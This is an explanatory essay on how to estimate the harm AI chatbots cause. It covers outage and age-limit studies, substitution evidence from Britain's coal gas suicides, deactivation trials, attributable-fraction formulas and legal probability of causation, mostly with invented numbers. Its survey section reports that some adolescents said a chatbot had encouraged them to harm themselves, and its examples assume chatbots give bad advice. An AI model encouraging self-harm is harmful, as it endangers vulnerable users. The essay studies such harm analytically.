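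The figure of 10 per 10,000 compares the chatbot with whatever those 300,000 teenagers did instead. It doesn't measure the chatbot's effect on the 100,000 who kept using it, who may be the most attached to it. The data are consistent with the chatbot either harming or protecting this group. If it adds 40 cases per 10,000 among them, that is another 400 cases, more than the 300 it added among those who stopped. If it prevents 10 per 10,000, forcing them off it would cause 100 cases.

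False ages would distort the calculation too. If the company's records show use falling to 10%, but the true figure is 20% because many teenagers have re-registered as adults, the effect is 3 ÷ 0.20 = 15 per 10,000 rather than 10. The estimate is also uncertain because of chance. Even with a million teenagers in each age group, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 10 would run from about 0.7 to 19. With 100,000 in each group, researchers couldn't tell whether stopping had helped or hurt.

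In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) applied this method to ChatGPT, using its outages to study harm to learning. They followed 113 students in two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. They couldn't see who used ChatGPT, so they measured how closely each student's code resembled ChatGPT's solutions. They then matched the outages to the times when each student was working. Students' code was less like ChatGPT's during outages. The researchers estimated that submitting one answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered a student's grades on later questions by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the outages as an instrument, the estimated drop was 0.02.

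A student who struggles with a question spends longer on it and is more likely to run into an outage. Lehmann and colleagues adjusted for time spent, but an outage can itself make a student take longer. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Taken literally, ten copied answers would lower later grades by 0.6, yet the average grade was 0.95. In two laboratory experiments, the same researchers randomly gave some students access to ChatGPT and found no significant overall effect on learning. Those students could also ask for explanations, whereas the course study measured only the copying of solutions.

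### Suicide after Britain changed its gas supply

The best-known evidence on what people do when a danger disappears comes from Britain's household gas. Gas made from coal contained poisonous carbon monoxide, which suppliers gradually eliminated in the 1960s and early 1970s. England and Wales had 5,714 suicides in 1963, about 40% of them by household gas. By 1975, suicides by gas had almost ceased, and total suicides had fallen to 3,693.

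Nearly all of the roughly 2,290 gas suicides had therefore disappeared, while suicides by other methods had risen by about 260. If nothing else changed, about one in nine people who would have died by gas died by another method instead. Suicide was rising in most other European countries over the same years, so some of those 260 deaths might have occurred anyway.

*The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content of domestic gas fell. Suicides by other methods generally increased, in some groups markedly. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) found that a rise in overdose deaths partly offset the fall in gas suicides among women and younger men. Among older men, overdose deaths rose only slightly and suicides by all other methods fell. The withdrawal therefore appears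 to have saved a larger share of some groups than of others.

The apparent amount of substitution also varies with the years and country studied. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries and put the rise in other methods in England and Wales at 28%, compared with about 8% in the figures for 1963 and 1975. In the Netherlands, gas suicides almost disappeared but the overall suicide rate rose by 31%. Most of the increase in other suicides there must have had a cause other than substitution, because gas suicides fell by about 14 per million people while other suicides rose by 34 per million.

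Lim and colleagues plotted the change in suicides by the restricted poison against the change in other suicides for 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides and medicines. Complete substitution would give a slope of −1. The slope was −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14), and they concluded that changes in other methods were probably coincidental. This result is good evidence against complete substitution in general, but the comparison doesn't adjust for each country's existing trend. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, reports that for domestic gas, suicides by other methods increased in eight of 13 countries.

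The gas case undermines the assumption that people denied one source of harm will always find another. It is a less reliable guide to how much substitution to expect with chatbots, because someone who loses one chatbot can open another within a minute. The gas supply changed permanently for everyone, and no household could buy the old gas from a competitor.

### Paying people to stay away

Researchers can also arrange a withdrawal. Hunt Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those users socialised more offline and reported better well-being. In two larger experiments before the 2020 election, people gave up Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while control groups did so for one week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people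 who left Facebook and 0.041 among people who left Instagram. These small average improvements reflect the difference between using the platform and whatever people did with the time instead.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, most of them mainly for practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days, and a browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, including ChatGPT's.

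Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped for two weeks (p = 0.03). That group also interacted with more people in person, and its working hours didn't detectably change. Some participants said they had asked family, friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked a chatbot. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but no more among those who spent more time on it each day.

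This is the most direct evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use makes people slightly lonelier than their own substitutes would, but participants knew what they had given up and reported their own loneliness. The two-week group could earn $80 for staying away, compared with $5.71 for the controls, and the money might have paid for some of the socialising. More of the controls dropped out (26%, compared with 14% of the two-week group), although adjusting for this gave similar results. Everyone had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial left out people who would refuse, perhaps including those who depend on it most.

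Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being. They designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed improvements as small as those in the Facebook and Instagram experiments. Like those experiments, it was far too small to measure effects on suicide or psychosis.

### The harm of losing a chatbot

No published study appears to use a chatbot ban, outage, age limit or model change to estimate clinical harm, such as hospital admissions or suicide attempts. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) examined Reddit discussions of ChatGPT's December 2024 outage and described frustration, anxiety and jokes, but did not estimate harm.

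*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 events that disrupted people's relationships with AI companions, including Character.AI's limits on minors and OpenAI's removal of its GPT-4o model in August 2025. For 19 of these events, the study analyses about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before and 14 days after each one. It uses an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what people actually wrote. To account for wider changes in mood, the study also follows communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

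After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5% (95% interval from about −1% to 25%). The rise in expressions of suicidal thoughts was larger when a change removed or restricted something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. Stress rose at first, then began to ease.

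These results don't show how many people became suicidal. Software classified the posts, and upset users may have posted more than contented ones. Do and colleagues also chose most of the less drastic events partly because users had complained about them, which would tend to make disruptions look worse.

Even if the distress is real, it differs from the harm a chatbot adds while people use it. Suppose that, in the invented age rule, stopping prevents 450 cases but the shock of losing a companion causes 150, so the net fall is still 300. A regulator has to count the 150, because a ban would cause them. A researcher estimating the harm of continued use would want the 450, but a one-year study might not separate the two effects. A gradual withdrawal could reduce the shock, and following people for several years would show whether it fades.

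Some people may also lose help that they can't replace. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes a young user who lost access to a companion app because of an age restriction and wrote that it had "helped me manage my mental health". In *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise*, Stokel-Walker reports the psychologist Laura Vowels's argument that prohibition could backfire because mental health services are already stretched. A study of Character.AI's age limit could test both concerns by comparing emergency psychiatric visits among 16- and 17-year-olds with those among people just over 18. It would need reliable data on how many teenagers actually stopped using the chatbots, which companies rarely share.

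### When a withdrawal changes the substitutes

The methods above usually assume that one person's use of a chatbot doesn't affect anyone else. Statisticians call such effects interference. For example, a teenager who gives up a chatbot may spend more time with an 18-year-old friend. If such changes lowered harm among the older group in the invented case from 52 to 51 per 10,000, the difference-in-differences estimate would be that the rule prevented only 200 cases among the younger group instead of 300, and it would not include the benefit to the older group.

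Chatbots can also make the substitutes worse. A forum depends on experienced members who answer questions, and some may leave once they can ask a chatbot their own questions. In the original invented example, 20 in 10,000 people who use the forum come to harm. Suppose the figure was 8 before the forum's best members left, and that 300,000 people who don't use the chatbot still rely on the forum. The effect of withdrawing the chatbot then depends on how many people lose access to it and how the forum responds.

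| Withdrawal (invented numbers) | Forum risk per 10,000 | Cases prevented among a million chatbot users | Cases prevented among 300,000 forum users | Total |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| A few hundred users lose access, with the result scaled up to a million | 20 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Everyone loses access and the forum recovers | 8 | 360 | 360 | 720 |
| Everyone loses access and newcomers overwhelm the forum | 26 | 0 | −180 (adds 180) | −180 |

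A small trial would measure only the 120. A short outage would not show the effects of a lasting ban either, because members are unlikely to rebuild a community in an afternoon.

Search engines now give AI answers of their own. If those answers are as risky as the chatbot's, withdrawing the chatbot prevents little harm among people who switch to search engines, even if both are more dangerous than the search engines of 2021.

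Researchers can capture some interference by comparing whole schools or cities, where friends lose access together. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study could turn to relatives for help, but those relatives could still ask a chatbot when they needed help. If a whole city lost access, people might ask each other for help more often. Even a citywide experiment would do little to change a forum or search engine used worldwide.

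## Adding up to a population figure

It is hard to judge whether 120 added cases is a lot without knowing how many cases there are altogether. Epidemiologists usually put such numbers in proportion with the population attributable fraction, which is the share of all cases in a population that would not occur without an exposure:

*population attributable fraction = (cases that occur − cases that would occur without the exposure) ÷ cases that occur*

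*Population attributable fraction* (Mansournia and Altman, 2018) gives the example of Richard Doll's calculation for smoking in England and Wales. There were 11,189 deaths from lung cancer, and Doll estimated that there would have been 1,875 if nobody had smoked. The fraction attributable to smoking was therefore 9,314 ÷ 11,189, or 83%.

Nobody can count the deaths in a world without smoking, so researchers use relative risks to estimate the fraction of deaths attributable to smoking. Two formulas are common, and when estimating harm from chatbots, it is easy to put a correct relative risk into the wrong one.

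### Levin's formula and Miettinen's

Morton Levin introduced the older formula in 1953:

*fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p(RR − 1)]*

Here p is the share of the population exposed and RR is the relative risk. To apply the formula, we can place the invented chatbot's million users in a population of 10 million. The other 9 million use none of the options, and 6 per 10,000 of them, or 5,400 people, come to harm. Adding the 1,200 cases among chatbot users gives 6,600 cases in the population.

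Using the chatbot has a relative risk of 12 ÷ 6 = 2 compared with doing nothing. Since p is 0.1, Levin's formula gives 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 9.1%. That is 600 of the 6,600 cases, the same number the chatbot adds if all its users would otherwise have done nothing.

Olli Miettinen's formula starts from the cases instead of the population:

*fraction = share of cases exposed × (RR − 1) ÷ RR*

Chatbot users account for 1,200 of the 6,600 cases, or 18.2%, and half of that is again 9.1%. The formulas agree because everyone in this comparison would have the same risk without the chatbot. They can disagree if chatbot users would have had a different risk from non-users anyway, so researchers then adjust the relative risk for confounding.

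*Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem using an invented population in which 45% of people have high blood pressure. High blood pressure multiplies the risk of a disease by 1.5, from 10% to 15% among active people and from 20% to 30% among inactive people. A third of the people with high blood pressure are inactive, compared with one in eleven of the rest. Overall, 15% of the population have the disease and 12% would have it if nobody had high blood pressure, so the true attributable fraction is 20%.

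Levin's formula with the adjusted relative risk of 1.5 gives 18.4%, which is too low. People with high blood pressure are more often inactive, so even without high blood pressure their risk would be 13.3%, compared with the population's average of 12%. Miettinen's formula uses the share of cases with high blood pressure, 60%, and gives the right answer, 60% × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 20%.

Levin's formula uses the relative risk in two calculations. The first, how many of the cases are among exposed people, requires the unadjusted relative risk, because inactivity also adds to their cases. The second, how many of those cases the exposure caused, requires the adjusted relative risk. A single number is correct for both only if the two relative risks are equal. Miettinen's formula takes the share of cases that are among exposed people directly from data, so it needs only the adjusted relative risk.

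An evaluator who doesn't know that share can calculate it from the unadjusted relative risk, RRᵤ:

*share of cases exposed = p × RRᵤ ÷ [1 + p(RRᵤ − 1)]*

*Proportion of disease caused or prevented by a given exposure* (Miettinen, 1974) already included this step, but Ferguson and colleagues say the step has received little attention. Researchers often put adjusted relative risks into Levin's formula because published studies are more likely to report how common an exposure is in the population than among cases. The resulting error is usually small compared with the other uncertainties. But for a given amount of confounding, it is proportionally larger when the exposure is rare, which could matter for a chatbot that a small, troubled group uses in a crisis.

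Using an unadjusted relative risk in Levin's formula is often worse. The invented chatbot with no effect appeared to have a relative risk of 1.65 because its users were more often distressed than searchers. If 10% of a population used it and everyone else searched, Levin's formula would attribute 6.1% of cases to it.

### Putting the substitutes into the calculation

The chatbot adds 120 of the 6,600 cases, or 1.8%. The 9.1% overstates this marginal harm because only 30% of the chatbot's users would otherwise have done nothing. Putting the relative risk against the substitute mix, 12 ÷ 10.8 = 1.11, into Levin's formula gives 0.0111 ÷ 1.0111, or 1.1%, which is too low.

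The other 9 million people have a risk of only 6 per 10,000. The 1.1% figure wrongly assumes that they also have the substitutes' risk of 10.8 per 10,000, which would give the population 10,920 cases, of which 120 is 1.1%. An evaluator who multiplied 1.1% by the real total of 6,600 would report about 73 added cases instead of 120.

The potential impact fraction avoids this mistake. It is the share of cases that would not occur if people shifted from the present pattern of exposure to another specified pattern:

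*potential impact fraction = [ sum of (P × RR) − sum of (P′ × RR) ] ÷ sum of (P × RR)*

P is the share of the population using each option now, and P′ is the share that would use it under the other pattern. All the relative risks must have the same reference group, here people who do nothing. The relative risks are therefore 12 ÷ 6 = 2 for the chatbot, 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 for search, 20 ÷ 6 = 3.33 for the forum and 1 for doing nothing.

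Without the chatbot, half of its million users, or 5% of the whole population, would use search instead. Another 2% of the population would move to the forum, and 3% would join the 90% who already do nothing.

| Option (invented numbers) | RR | Share now | Share without the chatbot | Share × RR now | Share × RR without the chatbot |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Chatbot | 2 | 10% | 0% | 0.200 | 0 |
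| Search | 1.67 | 0% | 5% | 0 | 0.083 |
| Forum | 3.33 | 0% | 2% | 0 | 0.067 |
| Nothing | 1 | 90% | 93% | 0.900 | 0.930 |
| Whole population | | 100% | 100% | 1.100 | 1.080 |

The potential impact fraction is (1.100 − 1.080) ÷ 1.100, or 1.8%. If all 10 million people did nothing, there would be 6,000 cases. The present pattern has 1.1 times as many, or 6,600, and the pattern without the chatbot has 1.08 times as many, or 6,480. The difference is the 120 cases.

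Miettinen's formula gives the same result in fewer steps. The chatbot's users have 18.2% of the cases. Their relative risk is 1.11 compared with what they would otherwise use, so a tenth of their cases are extra, and a tenth of 18.2% is 1.8%.

This shortcut also works when chatbot users are unlike everyone else. Suppose the million users are a vulnerable group with twice the original risk under every option. They would have 2,400 cases with the chatbot and 2,160 with their substitutes, so the chatbot would add 240 of the population's 7,800 cases, or 3.1%. The potential impact fraction would still be 1.8%, because neither the shares nor the relative risks have changed. Miettinen's formula would give the correct 3.1%, because the users would now have 30.8% of the cases. An evaluator who can find out how many of the people harmed had used the chatbot should therefore prefer Miettinen's formula.

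### How much the answer depends on the mix

The fraction and the number of added cases are equally sensitive to the substitute mix. In the next table, the share who would do nothing stays at 30% while the split between search and the forum varies.

| Would use the forum (invented numbers) | Would search | Risk per 10,000 without the chatbot | Cases the chatbot adds | Share of the 6,600 cases |
| :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
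| 10% | 60% | 9.8 | 220 | 3.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 10.8 | 120 | 1.8% |
| 30% | 40% | 11.8 | 20 | 0.3% |
| 40% | 30% | 12.8 | −80 (prevents 80) | −1.2% |

The estimate of added cases falls by 10 for each percentage point of users shifted from search to the forum, and the chatbot reduces harm overall if more than 32% of its users would have gone to the forum. Every row assumes the same 1,200 people harmed while using the chatbot, so better records of those cases wouldn't narrow the range of estimates.

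An evaluator can express this uncertainty by simulation. Ogbo, Page and colleagues (2018) did this in *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding*, which examined why mothers in Nigeria give babies food or drink other than breast milk. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with slightly different inputs each time, drawing each share from a beta distribution, which produces values between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of each relative risk from a normal distribution.

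Suppose the invented mix came from a survey of 200 chatbot users, of whom 100 would have searched, 40 would have used the forum and 60 would have done nothing. The evaluator would draw the three shares together from a Dirichlet distribution, a version of the beta distribution for several shares that always add up to 100%. Drawing them separately could produce a mix that adds up to 95% or 105%, which would leave out some users or count some twice.

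Suppose also that the relative risk has a 95% confidence interval from 1.39 to 2.00 for search and from 2.78 to 4.00 for the forum, and that the risks with the chatbot and with doing nothing are known exactly. The evaluator calculates the number of added cases for each of the 10,000 draws, then leaves out the 250 lowest and 250 highest results. The remaining results would run from about 25 cases prevented to 250 added, and the chatbot would prevent harm in roughly one draw in twenty.

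Surveying 2,000 users instead of 200 would narrow this range only slightly, to between about 10 cases prevented and 230 added, because most of the uncertainty now comes from the relative risks. The evaluator would do better to spend the money studying how dangerous the forum is.

A simulation also covers only the uncertainty the evaluator puts into it. If the 200 people surveyed were ordinary users, and the users who come to harm would have done something different, all 10,000 draws would share the same error. It is better to repeat the simulation under each plausible assumption about the people at risk and report the ranges separately, because a single merged range would look more certain than it is.

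### Naming the intervention

In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, Levine (2006) argues that the fraction means little as a measure of preventable disease unless someone can name an intervention that would prevent the disease. The usual calculation compares today's population with one in which exposed people's risk immediately falls to that of unexposed people and nothing else changes. No obesity treatment does that. Persuading people to eat better and exercise would affect deaths differently from giving everyone liposuction, and neither effect would necessarily match the calculated fraction.

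The 9.1% for the invented chatbot, for example, corresponds to 600 cases. To prevent them, a government would have to remove the chatbot and also stop its former users from searching or asking on the forum, which no ban on a chatbot could do. Interventions that a government or company could carry out have quite different fractions, which follow from the baselines in the earlier example.

| What changes (invented numbers) | Cases prevented | Share of the 6,600 cases |
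| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Chatbot users do nothing instead | 600 | 9.1% |
| The chatbot gets stronger safeguards | 300 | 4.5% |
| All chatbots disappear and users turn to other substitutes | 120 | 1.8% |
| Only this chatbot disappears and rivals remain | 48 | 0.7% |

Improving the chatbot would prevent more cases than removing it, because the improved version would be safer than the average substitute. Someone who saw only the 1.8% figure might conclude the chatbot was a minor problem and miss the 300 cases its developer could prevent.

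Levine also warns that defining exposure broadly can inflate the fraction. If we counted being over 15 as an exposure, it would account for 100% of breast cancer, but that figure wouldn't help us understand the causes. Similarly, the fraction could be larger if we counted everyone who has ever opened a chatbot as exposed than if we counted only people who take a serious problem to one, even if the average user in the larger group were in less danger.

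Epidemiologists have names for some of these comparisons. Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez distinguished four alternative patterns of exposure, which *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* defines. The theoretical minimum is the pattern with the lowest risk, even if no one could achieve it. A plausible minimum is imaginable but may be unlikely soon. A feasible minimum is one that some population has already reached, and a cost-effective minimum also accounts for the cost of the change.

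In the example, everyone doing nothing is the theoretical minimum. The stronger safeguards are plausible if engineers can describe them, and become feasible once a chatbot with similar users has reached a risk of 9 per 10,000. The substitute mix is a forecast of what people would do, including some who would choose the most dangerous option, so it fits none of these types, which are targets.

The choice of comparison can matter more than any statistical refinement. Ogbo and colleagues calculated that four factors, including home births and mothers' lack of schooling, together accounted for 52.8% of the cases in which babies were not exclusively breastfed. When they instead assumed only changes that community programmes or recent trends had shown to be realistic, the figure fell to 10.5%, with a 95% interval from −5.4% to 24.7%. For mothers' education alone, it fell from 22.8% to 0.5%. They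 put adjusted relative risks into Levin's formula, so the larger figures may be somewhat wrong, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Even a feasible intervention can't undo the past. *Potential health gains and health losses in eleven EU countries* points out that a policy can turn a smoker into a former smoker but not into someone who has never smoked. Similarly, someone who stopped seeing friends because of a chatbot may not get them back when it closes. Forouzanfar, Afshin and colleagues (2016), in *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, therefore separate the attributable burden, the present harm that a different past would have avoided, from the avoidable burden, the future harm that a change made now could prevent. If the chatbot has been around for years, the 120 cases are an estimate of the attributable burden, and a ban might at first prevent fewer.

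The attributable fraction also depends on how long researchers follow people. In *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, Ferguson and O'Connell (2024) found in simulated data that a population without high blood pressure would avoid 39.7% of events within one year but only 17.6% within nine years. They explain that this is typical of an event such as death, which can be delayed but not prevented. If a chatbot mostly brings forward crises that would have happened later, the fraction attributed to it will also shrink with longer follow-up.

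### Fractions that add up to more than 100%

The fractions of a harm attributed to its different causes don't have to add up to 100%. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* (Plass, Hilderink and colleagues, 2022) lists eleven groups of risk factors for ischaemic heart disease in the European Union in 2019. Diet and high blood pressure each account for 56% of the burden, high LDL cholesterol for 48% and tobacco for 27%. The eleven fractions add up to 269%.

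These fractions overlap because a single illness can depend on several causes. Suppose 100 people come to harm only because they are both isolated and given bad advice by a chatbot. Ending their isolation would prevent all 100 cases, and so would correcting the advice. Each cause therefore has a fraction of 100%, and the two add up to 200%, even though there are only 100 cases to prevent. The opposite happened with the four identical chatbots in the earlier example, which each added no cases alone but added 120 together.

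If the causes are independent, Plass and colleagues recommend combining the fractions by multiplication:

*combined fraction = 1 − (1 − fraction₁) × (1 − fraction₂) × ...*

For the eleven heart disease fractions, this gives about 97%. The formula keeps the total below 100%, but the causes are often not independent. People who smoke are more likely to drink, and diet affects heart disease partly by raising blood pressure. Loneliness and chatbot use could each affect the other, so combining their fractions with this formula could be misleading.

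*Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) deals with this by modelling how the causes affect each other, then averaging each cause's contribution over many orders of removal, as the Shapley value did for the four chatbots.

If a headline attributes 5% of some harm to chatbots, other causes may still be responsible for more than 95% of it. Readers also can't infer from the 5% figure how likely it is that a chatbot caused a particular person's harm.

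### Which numbers exist today

A calculation like the one above can't yet be done for any real chatbot harm, because some of the inputs are missing. The most complete numbers are for mental health in the United States.

In a survey by Perlis and colleagues, 10.3% of adults used generative AI daily for any purpose, including 5.3% who used it several times a day. Ueda and colleagues measured a more relevant use, mental health support, and found that 35% used AI for it in a typical week, though their survey covered only adults under 50. The share of people exposed could therefore differ by a factor of three depending on the definition, even before accounting for risk.

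The total harm is also known for some outcomes. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, the American suicide rate in 2022 was 14.2 per 100,000 people, up 5% from 2020. At that rate, a population of 100 million would have 14,200 suicides a year. If a chatbot accounted for 1.8% of them, as in the invented example, it would add about 260 deaths. That would be a serious harm, but smaller than the change over those two years, so national totals alone would be unlikely to reveal it.

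We lack a causal relative risk. Levin's formula would attribute 3% of depression to AI if we used the 10.3% of adults who use AI daily and their 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. That figure would be almost worthless, because the association may come entirely from confounding, and the survey compared daily users with people who never use AI, not with people using substitutes. The formula is also reliable only when there is no confounding to adjust for, and this odds ratio is an adjusted one.

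Surveys of harmful experiences don't measure the harm that chatbots add. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 47.1% reported at least one harm related to an AI chatbot, and 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. These figures are based on what teenagers remember a chatbot writing, and don't show how many were injured. To estimate marginal harm, researchers would need to know how often the same teenagers would otherwise have met such encouragement on forums or social media, and how often encouragement from each source leads to an injury.

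The substitute mix is also missing for the people who matter most, those who later attempt suicide. Surveys and experiments on what people would use instead mostly cover ordinary users or people giving up social media. None measures what this group would have done without a chatbot, or how dangerous each alternative would have been for them.

Researchers don't know what share of cases involved chatbot use, but it would be fairly inexpensive to find out if hospitals and coroners routinely recorded whether a person had discussed the problem with a chatbot. Under Miettinen's formula, the attributable fraction cannot exceed that share. If 4% of people treated for self-harm had taken their distress to a chatbot, and one person's use doesn't affect others, then removing chatbots could prevent at most 4% of those cases, regardless of the relative risk or what people would use instead. A low share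 would therefore rule out the highest estimates of harm, but a high share would not show that chatbots caused the cases, since people in distress may turn to chatbots without being harmed by them.

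## Whether a population figure can say what caused one case

If someone comes to harm after using the invented chatbot, a court may have to decide whether the chatbot caused it. The population attributable fraction doesn't answer this, because it also covers people who never used the chatbot. A closer figure is the attributable fraction among the exposed, which is the number of extra cases among users divided by all the cases among users:

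*attributable fraction among the exposed = (RR − 1) ÷ RR*

Compared with doing nothing, using the chatbot has a relative risk of 2, so the attributable fraction is 50%, or 600 of the 1,200 cases. Compared with using the substitute mix, the relative risk is 12 ÷ 10.8, or about 1.11, so the attributable fraction is 10%, or 120 cases.

Readers may take the 10% as the probability of causation, which is the chance that a particular user's harm would not have occurred without the chatbot. That chance describes our knowledge of the case, since the chatbot either made the difference for that person or didn't. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, compare the case to a ball drawn from a box in which 60% of the balls are blue. Once the ball is drawn and hidden behind a screen, it is either blue or not, and some statisticians refuse to assign a probability to its being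 blue.

### The doubled-risk rule

Claimants in American civil cases usually must show that their account is more likely true than not. When the relative risk is above 2, the attributable fraction among the exposed is above 50%, and some courts conclude that the exposure more likely than not caused the illness of anyone similar to the people studied. Green and colleagues explained this reasoning in a chapter of a manual for American judges. The latest version, the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (2025), keeps much of the earlier text, according to Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026), a post on a defence lawyer's blog.

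Many courts let a claimant with a relative risk above 2 go to a jury, and some also turn away claimants whose relative risk is lower. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists many decisions of the second kind, including a federal court's in *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001). A 2005 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* accepts letting claimants above 2 go to a jury but calls a fixed threshold "usually inappropriate", because other evidence can raise or lower the probability for a particular person.

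For the same chatbot and the same injury, the choice of baseline can decide the outcome under this rule. In the invented example, a comparison with doing nothing puts the claimant exactly on the threshold. If the risk of doing nothing were 5.9 per 10,000 instead of 6, the fraction would be 50.8% and the claimant could win. A comparison with the substitute mix gives 10%, and the claimant would lose. If the court asks what a more careful chatbot would have done, as courts usually do in negligence cases, the risk of 9 per 10,000 from the earlier example gives 25%.

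The rule also treats whole groups of claimants alike. If the relative risk were just above 2, a company might have to compensate all 1,200 people, although only about 600 of the cases were extra. If it were 1.11, the company would pay nothing, although 120 of the cases were extra. Green and colleagues note that Judge Richard Posner has favoured damages in proportion to the probability that the product caused the claimant's case. At a relative risk of 1.11, each of the 1,200 would then receive a tenth of their losses. Courts had not adopted this approach for toxic substances when Green and colleagues wrote.

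Any such calculation needs a relative risk that reflects cause and effect. Ueda and colleagues' odds ratio of 2.42 linking heavy AI use to suicidal thoughts would give 59%, but the thoughts may have come before the heavy use. A lawyer who used that ratio would be assuming that AI use caused the thoughts, which is the point in dispute.

### Cases that don't raise the total

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object to the rule even when the relative risk is correct. The formula counts only excess cases, meaning the increase in the total. An exposure can also play a part in cases that leave the total unchanged, by making a harm happen sooner or by replacing another cause. *Graphical comparisons of relative disease burden across multiple risk factors* (Ferguson, O'Leary and colleagues, 2019) describes their distinction between the excess fraction and the aetiological fraction,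 which is the share of cases that the exposure caused. Researchers can estimate the aetiological fraction only under certain conditions.

Of the 1,200 cases described earlier, the chatbot made the difference in 300 and played a part in 900, counting people like Tom, who would have found the same bad advice elsewhere. Its marginal harm was 120 cases. The excess fraction is therefore 10% (120 of 1,200), the probability of causation for a randomly chosen case is 25% (300 of 1,200), and the aetiological fraction is 75% (900 of 1,200). A perfect trial would give a relative risk of 1.11, but we couldn't calculate the 25% or the 75% from it.

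Timing can cause a similar gap. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a cause of a case as something without which the disease would not have occurred when it did. Suppose 540 users would come to harm in the first half of the year and 540 in the second if they used their substitutes. The chatbot adds 120 cases in the first half and brings 480 forward from the second. The totals for the year are still 1,200 with the chatbot and 1,080 with the substitutes, and the excess fraction is still 10%. But 600 people, half of those harmed, came to harm when they did because of the chatbot. Someone whose breakdown came four months early would normally receive less compensation than someone who would otherwise never have had one, but the chatbot still caused the early breakdown.

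Green and colleagues say that, for most chronic diseases of adulthood, studies can't distinguish cases brought forward from new ones. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that epidemiologists can calculate the relative risk separately for different periods after first exposure. That would work here, because the first half of the year has 1,140 cases with the chatbot and 540 without it. The relative risk is 2.1, and the difference is the full 600 cases brought forward. It would fail if the chatbot also delayed harm for 480 other people from the first half to the second. The first half would then have 660 cases against 540, a difference of only 120, because the delayed cases would offset most of those brought forward. The reply therefore holds where an exposure only speeds up harm, which is a safer assumption for asbestos than for a chatbot that may calm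 some people and unsettle others.

### How much group data can reveal

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out the tightest limits that group data place on the probability of causation. If p₁ is the risk with the chatbot and p₀ is the risk the same people would have with their substitutes, and there is no confounding, the limits are

*lowest possible value = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁, or 0 if this is negative*

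*highest possible value = (1 − p₀) ÷ p₁, or 1 if this is above 1*

In the example, p₁ is 0.0012 and p₀ is 0.00108. The lowest value is 0.00012 ÷ 0.0012, or 10%. The second formula gives about 832, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the highest value is 100%. The probability that the chatbot caused a given user's harm could therefore be anything from 10% to 100%.

This range assumes that both risks are known exactly, so a larger study would not narrow it. It is the earlier range for gross harm, 120 to 1,200 people, expressed as a share of the 1,200 cases. The upper limit falls below 100% only when the outcome is common. If 80% of users felt lonely with a chatbot and 70% would have felt lonely with their substitutes, the range would be 12.5% to 37.5%. For outcomes as rare as a suicide attempt or a psychotic episode, the upper limit stays at 100% even with perfect trials and usage records.

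The lower limit is the exact answer only if the chatbot never protects anyone who would otherwise have come to harm. Data can disprove this assumption but can't prove it. The same difficulty arises when the effect has several levels, such as mild and severe harm. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) obtains exact probabilities in that case only with an assumption that data cannot validate.

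The assumption is false in the original example, because the people who would otherwise use a forum have 160 fewer cases with the chatbot. Calculating the limits separately for each group raises the overall lower limit.

| What users would have done (invented numbers) | Cases with the chatbot | Cases with the substitute | Range for the probability of causation |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Searched | 600 | 500 | 17% to 100% |
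| Asked on the forum | 240 | 400 | 0% to 100% |
| Done nothing | 360 | 180 | 50% to 100% |
| All users, from the totals alone | 1,200 | 1,080 | 10% to 100% |
| All users, from the three groups | 1,200 | 1,080 | 23% to 100% |

The 23% is the earlier minimum of 280 people harmed, divided by 1,200.

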